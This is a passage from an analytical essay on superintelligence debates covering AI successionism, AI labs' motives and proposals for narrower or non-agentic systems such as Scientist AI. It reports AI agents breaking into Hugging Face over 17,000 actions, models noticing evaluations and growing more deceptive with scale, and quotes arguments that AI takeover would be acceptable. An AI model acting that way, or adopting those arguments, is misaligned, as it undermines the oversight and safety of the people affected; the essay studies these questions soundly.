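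Even if these speakers are right, waiting could improve the odds further. Suppose, as in Binder's model, that a safe superintelligence would end all other dangers and that safety work removes 10 per cent of the AI risk each year. Launching at a 10 per cent risk would make sense only if the other dangers had about a 1.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity every year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one in three chance of surviving another century. Somebody who expects engineered pathogens to become that dangerous has reason to hurry. With the 0.1 per cent danger in the earlier example, waiting would be better.

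### What successionists claim

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than any we can imagine, shouldn't we let it?

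People who talk this way may be claiming that AI will inevitably replace humanity, that this would be acceptable, or that it would be good. The differences matter because someone could think replacement is inevitable but terrible, or that it would be good but humanity will probably prevent it.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will inevitably succeed humans. In a 2023 talk quoted in *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, he said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and "need not be viewed as bad in any way". In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: there is no world government or consensus that could decide how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things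 around will gain resources and power over time.

The last step is the most doubtful. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not end up controlling it, although a superintelligence might be much better at winning power than they were. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Sutton sets no date and counts humans who augment themselves with AI as successors too.

Sutton has also suggested that replacement would be acceptable even if AIs took over and killed everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. After imagining that outcome, Sutton asked, "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He called it arrogant to think that our form should last for ever. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company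 told Vox's reporter that he was okay with humans not surviving. He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

Others say that replacement would be good. In a 2012 TEDx talk, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" towards ever greater complexity and to be content with that role. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, wanted people to welcome a future that belongs to "the children of our minds". In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Sutton told Patel that designed minds are one of the four great stages of the universe, and in *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February 2026, he said people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

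Some people want humanity to change beyond recognition but still reject AI successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that much of Silicon Valley wants posthumans to take over from our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of us, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. It can be hard to tell which view someone holds. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace humans, the idea Musk had opposed in his argument with Page. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans.

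### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, makes a more careful case that does not rely on a cosmic purpose. He is replying to people who use Bostrom's reasoning to argue for delaying AI. They say an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability would justify almost any delay.

Barnett answers that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to build a future. AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could go on to settle the galaxy themselves. If their lives matter as much as human lives, most of the value Bostrom counted would survive. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, should then see human extinction by AI as a disaster for the people who die but not as the loss of the whole future.

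The argument depends on AIs being moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Barnett says in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients and that we should not discriminate against them for running on silicon. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that even unaligned AIs have "comparable moral value to humans". He expects them to be conscious under various physicalist theories, which explain the mind as a physical process, and to have much in common with us because they learn from human data.

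Concern for the far future stops favouring delay only if we have no reason to expect AI civilisations to be worse than human ones on average. If an AI civilisation had 90 per cent of the value of a human one, preventing a takeover would save only a tenth of the future's value, but cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. Barnett thinks we have no reason to expect AI civilisations to be worse. He says they could turn out much better or much worse than ours, and that advocates of delay rarely give evidence for the pessimistic view.

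If he is right, the choice should depend on the interests of living people, many of whom would die during a delay. In one of Barnett's examples, a ten-year pause halves a 2 per cent risk of extinction, but about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, die during the pause. The example assumes that without the pause, AI could have saved all of them, starting on the first day. The result also depends on the low starting risk. If the pause halved a 20 per cent risk, it would prevent more deaths on average than it allowed.

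Not knowing whether AI successors would be better is also a reason to wait. If humanity stays in control for another century and then learns that AIs would build a better civilisation, it can still hand over to them, whereas nobody can reverse an AI takeover that turns out worse. On the impersonal view, almost nothing is lost by waiting, since a century is one ten-millionth of a billion years. One objection is that people who keep control may never give it up, whatever they learn. Barnett worries that society tends to regulate technology too heavily. But waiting too long still seems a smaller risk than a takeover by minds we know so little about.

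### Whether the successors would be conscious

For anyone who thinks that only conscious beings matter, a galaxy full of AIs that felt nothing would be as empty as a lifeless one. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 67 per cent of the 254 AI researchers who answered the question thought that AI able to feel and suffer could exist someday. That is decent support for the possibility, but it does not show whether the particular AI that displaced humanity would be conscious.

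The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), hopes that anything smart enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. But he thinks that only a few kinds of information processing may produce consciousness. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. Competition would favour useful traits, so consciousness would survive among AI successors only if it were useful or accompanied something useful.

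Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parable about an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are endlessly varied and complex, but nobody is there to watch them, because the AI never had feelings. The parable is a good answer to Schmidhuber because it describes a universe that has become more complex and lost everything of value.

### Whether their lives would be good

Conscious successors could also be miserable. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that future lives would be worth living because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But it would also have to want to provide them. Humans mostly want their descendants to be happy, while an AI that had seized power might create billions of working minds without caring how they felt.

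Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They oppose rushing because they expect that an AI people do not understand would have little interest in filling the universe with flourishing minds, and would take the resources anyone else would need to do so. Barnett's point about human data counts somewhat against this expectation, because an AI that learns from our writing learns what people value. But an AI can know what people value without valuing it, and nobody has seen what happens to an AI's aims after it has redesigned itself many times.

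The number of possible AIs raises another problem. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, discuss the possibility that the combined interests of AI systems could outweigh those of humans. *Eigenism* (2026) relates this to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total happiness counts, a hundred trillion barely happy AIs in data centres could be better than human civilisation, in which case we ought to replace it with them. *Eigenism* avoids this result by giving moral weight only to well-being that is connected to others, so billions of interchangeable, isolated AIs would add little. But that seems to make a hermit's happiness count for less than other people's, and the well-being of AIs with close ties to one another might still count. One can also reject the idea that enough barely good lives outweigh any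 number of excellent ones. That would not undermine Barnett's argument, which needs only AIs whose lives are about as good as ours.

### Whether human survival matters for its own sake

Barnett thinks that if the successors would be conscious and happy, anyone who objects to replacement for reasons beyond concern for the people now alive is favouring the human species as a category. He compares this to a nationalist who values the nation above the people who live in it. He also points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others.

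The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He argues that in general Darwinian theory, a descendant is any later thing that inherits one's tendencies, so AIs that inherit our culture are literally our descendants, even without our DNA. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. But Hanson adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those who do least harm to other descendants, which would count against an AI that wiped out our children.

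Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. Alexander thinks resisting the aliens would be no more prejudiced than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists, because what matters is the right to life, liberty and property.

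That is persuasive about replacement by force, but it barely applies to a peaceful end in which people had fewer children until none were left. In that case, the objection has to rest on what people care about. Vox's article argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". People can want humanity to continue in the way they want their family or language to continue, without believing it is superior to others. A strict utilitarian would give that wish no more weight than any other preference. But people alive today hold that wish, so Barnett's comparison with a nationalist who puts the nation above its people does not quite fit.

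### The people who would die

Critics' most direct complaint is that successionists treat the deaths of everyone alive as acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destruction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", even if the minds that follow are wonderful. They say that killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves.

Some successionists deny that they accept such harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, and cites Faggella's work as an example. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Barnett agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but replies that people also die while waiting for medicine that AI could bring.

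Sutton's condition is hard to reconcile with his question about whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since people would not have agreed to that. If he means the condition seriously, it rules out launching any system that might take over without people's consent. Merging with AI might let people join the successors by choice, but Alexander doubts that the merger would last. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force, and he thinks that creating them would take the same work as making AI trustworthy. So a successionist who insists on consent has much the same reason to go slowly as someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

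### How common the view is

It is unclear how many AI researchers hold the successor view. Vox says it is "not a fringe view" and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, though attendees did not necessarily share the view. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price called its supporters "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and described it as "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, but these estimates do not measure whether respondents would welcome that outcome.

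In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit expects such views to spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it is a relief to believe that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may explain why some people find these views attractive, but it does not show that the views are wrong.

A milder idea, called "handoverism", may be more common. It means letting AI systems take charge while humans live on. Axios has reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* shows how divided the industry is. Amodei and his colleague Jan Leike reject the idea, and OpenAI's Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control, but Mowshowitz thinks no company has a workable alternative. Altman speculated in 2015 that superhuman AI might become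 a "descendent of humanity". Torres's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) reports that Altman wrote on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them".

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a big AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no alternative. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possibilities.

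## Profit, power and curiosity as motives

Some people help to build superintelligence without expecting it to go well, like the man who told Teslo that he saw no alternative. So the reasons companies give in public may not be why the work continues. Critics suggest other motives, including profit, power, glory, scientific curiosity and something close to religious faith. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached a jury in 2026, exposed the company's founders' private emails and a diary. The same year, Anthropic had to describe its business and its dangers to investors before listing its shares.

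### Money

Money does not explain why people joined OpenAI at the start. *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong collection of messages from the lawsuit, includes Brockman's February 2016 notes on pay. Founding staff earned $275,000 a year plus some stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator. Facebook had informally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.

By 2017 the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. That September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", admitting that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years "drive our decisions". Because they thought their own shares were good enough, they had not objected to a structure that could have given Musk sole control of AGI. Their admission is the clearest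 evidence in the emails that money affected a decision about safety.

Brockman's diary is harder to interpret. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote the question in its title days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. He testified that he had planned to give $100,000 to the non-profit but never did, and that he owned shares in the chip company Cerebras at times while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips. He also said money still comes second to the mission. When Musk's lawyer asked why he had not donated $29 billion of his stake, he answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

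Brockman could have given away his shares without slowing OpenAI much, so the mission does not explain why he kept them. But someone can want to be rich and also believe in the mission, and a diary entry cannot show which mattered more. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complains that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively when they cited Brockman's remark that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms because they did not want to accept them and then break them. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was asked to rule on his legal claims, not on Brockman's motives.

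Anthropic would face commercial pressure even if nobody there cared about getting rich. The company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of these deals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors are therefore funding recursive self-improvement, the process that worries safety researchers most.

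Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Willison (2026) found in its incorporation papers that this purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". This gives the directors a legal reason to put safety ahead of profit. But because the purpose is to develop advanced AI, they would find it harder to argue that stopping was the best way to serve it.

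### Power and glory

In his first plans for OpenAI, in June 2015, Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and that he and four others would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Two years later Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. OpenAI claims that he also wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. That is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the emails confirm that Musk's co-founders feared his wish for control at the time.

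In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Altman replied by email the next morning, saying only that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

Anthropic's founders once seemed readier to give up control. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes them handing control of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of experts with a limited financial stake in the company's success. The trust will still choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz found that the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according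 to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). There is a good reason for this, since it keeps investors from forcing Anthropic to put profit first, but it also leaves very few people able to stop the founders.

Häggström thinks Amodei is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He bases this on the last paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he reads as the words of a man who imagines himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. The paragraph mostly praises other people's courage, so it is weak evidence for this reading.

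A commenter on the OpenAI emails suggests a better test of motive. People who want to do the most important thing in the world, and think they would do it best, will seldom join somebody else's project to improve it. The history of the industry fits this well. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not want Google to get there first. Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all left and later founded rival companies. Each may have had good reason to distrust the others, but if they all feared a race, it is striking that none of them decided against adding another competitor.

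### Curiosity and faith

In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman told Stratechery that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence first drew him to AI. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Programmers normally have to understand a problem to solve it, and Brockman was fascinated that a machine that learns might solve problems nobody understands. Amodei similarly says in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he had no interest in making websites when he was at high school during the dot-com boom, because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth".

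Both men were leading very valuable companies when they gave these accounts, so they may have tidied up the story. It is still believable, since few people went into AI research for the money before about 2012. But curiosity explains the research better than the business. Someone who only wanted to know how intelligence works would not need to sell it to a billion people or finish before a rival.

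The evidence for religious motives is the thinnest. Musk has said that Larry Page wanted to create "basically digital God", but he said this after the two had fallen out. Coxon says that colleagues call the approach to self-improving AI "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to enikos.gr's *«Το ΑΙ μπορεί να μας σκοτώσει όλους έως το 2030»* (2026). Those words suggest that the speakers believe they are living through a decisive moment, and they may well be right. Amodei accuses some of those who warn about AI of using language "reminiscent of religion". Calling either side's beliefs religious does little to show that they are false.

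### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

Another criticism is that talk of superintelligence benefits AI companies whether or not they believe it. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Brian Merchant argues that the idea of AGI helps OpenAI attract investment, sell to businesses, recruit staff and gain influence. A columnist for ITWeb adds that if AI seems unstoppable, questions about cost and evidence sound like resistance to progress. Companies that promise extraordinary powers can also present themselves as the only people qualified to advise governments on controlling those powers. The columnist complains that the industry first asked for money because AI would cure every disease, and now cites AI's dangers to ask for more.

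OpenAI's founders thought about their mission partly as publicity. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, but gave only about $38 million before he left, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. A few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI advanced. Musk answered "Yup", so outsiders who took the company's openness for a lasting principle were mistaken.

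The marketing theory explains warnings of extinction less well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its share prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Long lists of risks are normal in such documents, so this one is poor evidence of either sincerity or marketing. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that the dangers gave small investors "every reason to question" the company's path. If fear sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasized the danger, but Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it played the danger down to sound more like a normal company.

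Fear may still impress governments and recruits, but the ITWeb columnist is right that this gives nobody the authority to write the rules for their own industry. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Whatever executives were saying about superintelligence at the time, OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July 2026, taking more than 17,000 actions over a few days.

### What insiders believe

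Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He says many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His posts appear in Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026).

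Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI have not taken in how much is at stake. He thinks people at Anthropic understand it well, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He considers Anthropic's efforts sincere, but rejects the idea that a private company should take such a gamble at all. He suggests that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

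Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. The two men seem to share much the same fear, so fear alone does not determine how someone responds.

There is also good evidence that some leaders held their stated beliefs before they could profit from them. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote privately to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He was therefore making the argument from rivalry before he had a rich company to defend. Brockman says he ran a weekly reading group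 on AI safety while working at the payments company Stripe. Alberto regards Amodei as a true believer, pointing out that he was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any.

Altman's 2015 argument now helps justify a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so he would lose much more by giving it up today than he would have then. This could affect his judgment even if he is sincere, because people check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion.

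### A new model ten days after a call to slow down

A motive is easier to judge when safety and profit would lead to different choices. Taken on its own, Amodei's call for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is a reason to leave longer gaps between models. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, Anthropic expects new models to drive its revenue and considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases essential to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay.

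So Anthropic acted in line with its commercial interest. But Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and had not promised that Anthropic would do so alone. In February, Anthropic had already removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop development if it could not manage the risks, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful companies take over. The argument from rivalry and the wish for revenue both favoured releasing Opus. Concern about speed did not outweigh the two together, but it is impossible to tell from this episode which of them decided the release.

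The following week OpenAI did the opposite: it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, and Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own share listing while the risks were growing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Both decisions probably cost OpenAI money. But another incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have cost it even more, so this isn't a clear case of putting safety ahead of profit either.

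The best test of motive would be a sacrifice that costs someone money without helping a rival. Some Anthropic employees have made one by pledging shares to charity, but Brockman's $30 billion stake doesn't meet the test. How a company divides its computing power is also informative, though rivalry affects that too. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety work. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, but the figure suggests that Anthropic puts capabilities first.

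### When motives matter

A bad motive does not refute an argument. Even if Amodei cared only about money, AI might still cure most diseases, and Bostrom's equations would give the same answers whatever he hoped to gain from them. Good motives don't prove an argument either, because sincere people have often been wrong about danger. Outsiders who can check the reasoning themselves can ignore who is offering it.

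Outsiders often cannot check whether a particular model is safe enough to release, because the developer has the model and most of the test results. Anthropic warned investors that its models may notice when it is evaluating them, which makes the results harder to trust and leaves more to the company's judgement. Its incentives bias that judgement towards release, even if everyone is honest. Suppose that delaying a model would cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, or about $1.7 billion. The company would bear all of that loss, but if it released the model and the model caused a global catastrophe, Anthropic's 5,300 employees would make up only about one in every 1.5 million of the people at risk.

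Sutskever and Brockman faced this problem in 2017. Musk had told them that he did not want to control AGI, but they still objected to creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". A safeguard of that kind works whatever the founder's motives are, and independent audits can likewise check a company's safety claims without anyone having to judge its sincerity. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York politician and critic of the industry, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI has since voluntarily agreed to let evaluators in. But if Bores is right, its lobbying is a stronger reason to distrust the company than Brockman's diary entries are.

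## The case for building narrower systems instead

Outsiders would have less need to judge a developer's motives if its systems could do less harm. Some researchers and executives argue that limited forms of AI could deliver most of the promised benefits without a general superintelligence that acts on its own.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting an AI system by confining its knowledge to one field, restricting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. The paper's own proposal is AI with no goals at all. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, has all three limits. A chatbot that knows something about every subject but can only answer questions has some of them. So an AI can be broad without being autonomous, and much of this debate is about which of the two makes it useful and which makes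 it dangerous.

### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he means systems built around particular problems, mostly confined to one domain, with "real restrictions on autonomy" and people always in control. He wants these limits because he thinks every company, start-up and government that had a general system able to keep improving itself would have to contain and align it for ever, and he writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they would do this. He thinks domain-specific superintelligences pose less severe problems and could still deliver "almost all the benefits of AI".

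He gives three examples. A medical superintelligence would diagnose illness and plan treatment at expert level anywhere in the world. AI for energy would help design batteries and new materials, run power grids and perhaps make fusion work. The third, a cheap AI companion for everyone, fits the plan badly. It would have to know about almost everything to teach children, run errands and discuss creative ideas, and it would need some autonomy for the errands.

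### The diagnosis study

Suleyman's main evidence is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which he says solved 85 per cent of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most earlier tests of this kind gave a model the whole case at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made the model gather the information itself, as a doctor does.

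They turned 304 published cases into interactive ones, each starting with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers. It made up plausible results for tests that the published case did not mention, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test would not help. Another model accepted the diagnosis if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the published one. The team estimated the cost of each test from an American health system's price list.

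MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In one case, a patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had fallen ill in hospital. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. The patient admitted it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

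| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined, using o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Suleyman's summary of these results is too generous to MAI-DxO. He writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests, but 20 per cent was their average, and the best of them reached 41 per cent. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85 per cent spent more than twice as much as the doctors. The version that was cheaper than the doctors scored about 80 per cent, still four times their average.

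The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist, and they could not look anything up or consult a colleague. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The journal selects difficult cases, and none of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show the system would work in a clinic.

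The result for o3 alone is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for narrow systems. Without any help from MAI-DxO, this general model closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the doctors and the best AI result. MAI-DxO is itself a way of directing general models, and it raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues attribute the superhuman performance to breadth, arguing that such models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

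So MAI-DxO has a narrow use, but it runs on a general model. The system does support the other half of Suleyman's plan, since one that only recommends tests and diagnoses can be very useful while a doctor makes the decisions. But somebody has to build the general model first, and any danger in that model exists whether or not a hospital uses it carefully.

### Tools that leave the decisions to people

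"Tool AI" commonly refers to systems that provide information or do a limited task and leave the decisions to people. A route planner finds the fastest road, but the driver decides whether to take it. In a more ambitious version, many tools would do the work of one general system, with people passing results from one to the next. A drug company might use one tool to find a target in the body, another to design a molecule and another to plan the trial. Insilico's work on rentosertib came fairly close to this.

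The weakness of having people approve a tool's recommendations is that they slow the process down. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, its users will probably stop checking its advice, and their employer will start to question paying them to approve it. The company can then write a simple program that carries out each recommendation automatically. The tool has not changed, but the tool and the program together now act without anyone's approval.

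### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the breadth of a general model but gives up its agency, meaning its pursuit of goals in the world. One of its two parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

A language model learns to continue human writing, which includes lies, so it can learn to lie. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. One possible explanation is that the writer was lying, so the AI could understand deception without practising it.

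A narrower AI system could help with research without running a laboratory. Suppose two theories about a protein's role in a disease are equally likely. Blocking the protein has a 90 per cent chance of shrinking the scar tissue in a patient's lungs if the first theory is true, and a 10 per cent chance if the second is true. If researchers block it and the tissue shrinks, the probability of the first theory rises from 50 to 90 per cent. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result would not help them choose between the theories. The AI could compare predictions to identify the most informative experiment, and people could decide whether to run it.

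Even a system that only makes predictions can influence the world, for instance by forecasting an election result that discourages people from voting. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system instead predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. They also design its training to have a single best solution, so that more computing power should bring it closer to the correct probabilities. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

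They also want to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI that does act. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It would have to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack had carried an independent one in 100,000 chance of disaster, each might have looked acceptable, but the total risk would have been about 16 per cent.

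This is the most promising of the narrower proposals because it would leave an AI much more useful than confining it to one field would. But it is a research plan, and a real version would only approximate the ideal probabilities. Its safety also depends on how people use it. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal and have a program carry out the answers. MAI-DxO shows how much a layer of instructions can change what an existing model does. Bengio and colleagues foresee that society may build superhuman agents anyway, which is one reason they propose the guardrail.

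### What specialised and general systems have achieved

AlphaFold is the best evidence that an AI can be far better than people at something important without being dangerous in the ways critics fear. It predicts the shapes of proteins and can do nothing else. But it had a precise question to answer and decades of laboratory measurements of protein structures to learn from, and both are rare elsewhere. Someone trying to find out why a promising Alzheimer's drug fails in patients, for example, has neither a question that precise nor comparable data.

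General models have done better on problems that are harder to define in advance. In 2025 o3 outperformed doctors at diagnosis with only a brief prompt telling it how to ask questions and order tests. The systems that proved open theorems and beat human records in AI research in 2026 were also developed from language models. Drug development is still the best field for specialized systems, but work on the drugs now in late trials began before general models were good enough to compete.

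The two approaches also work together. A general model can use a structure predictor as an instrument, much as a biologist does, and Amodei's virtual biologist would also invent new instruments. This makes specialised systems more valuable but weakens the argument that they remove the need for general ones.

### What Microsoft has built

Microsoft's record is a good test of whether a company that promises narrower systems will stick to them. In March 2026 it reorganised its AI division so that Suleyman could concentrate on building highly capable models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. In June he announced seven models. Most were for fairly narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, editing images or writing code, but one was MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model that scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition. Microsoft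 AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) also describes a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to develop a healthcare model. This project is the closest to the medical superintelligence Suleyman had promised.

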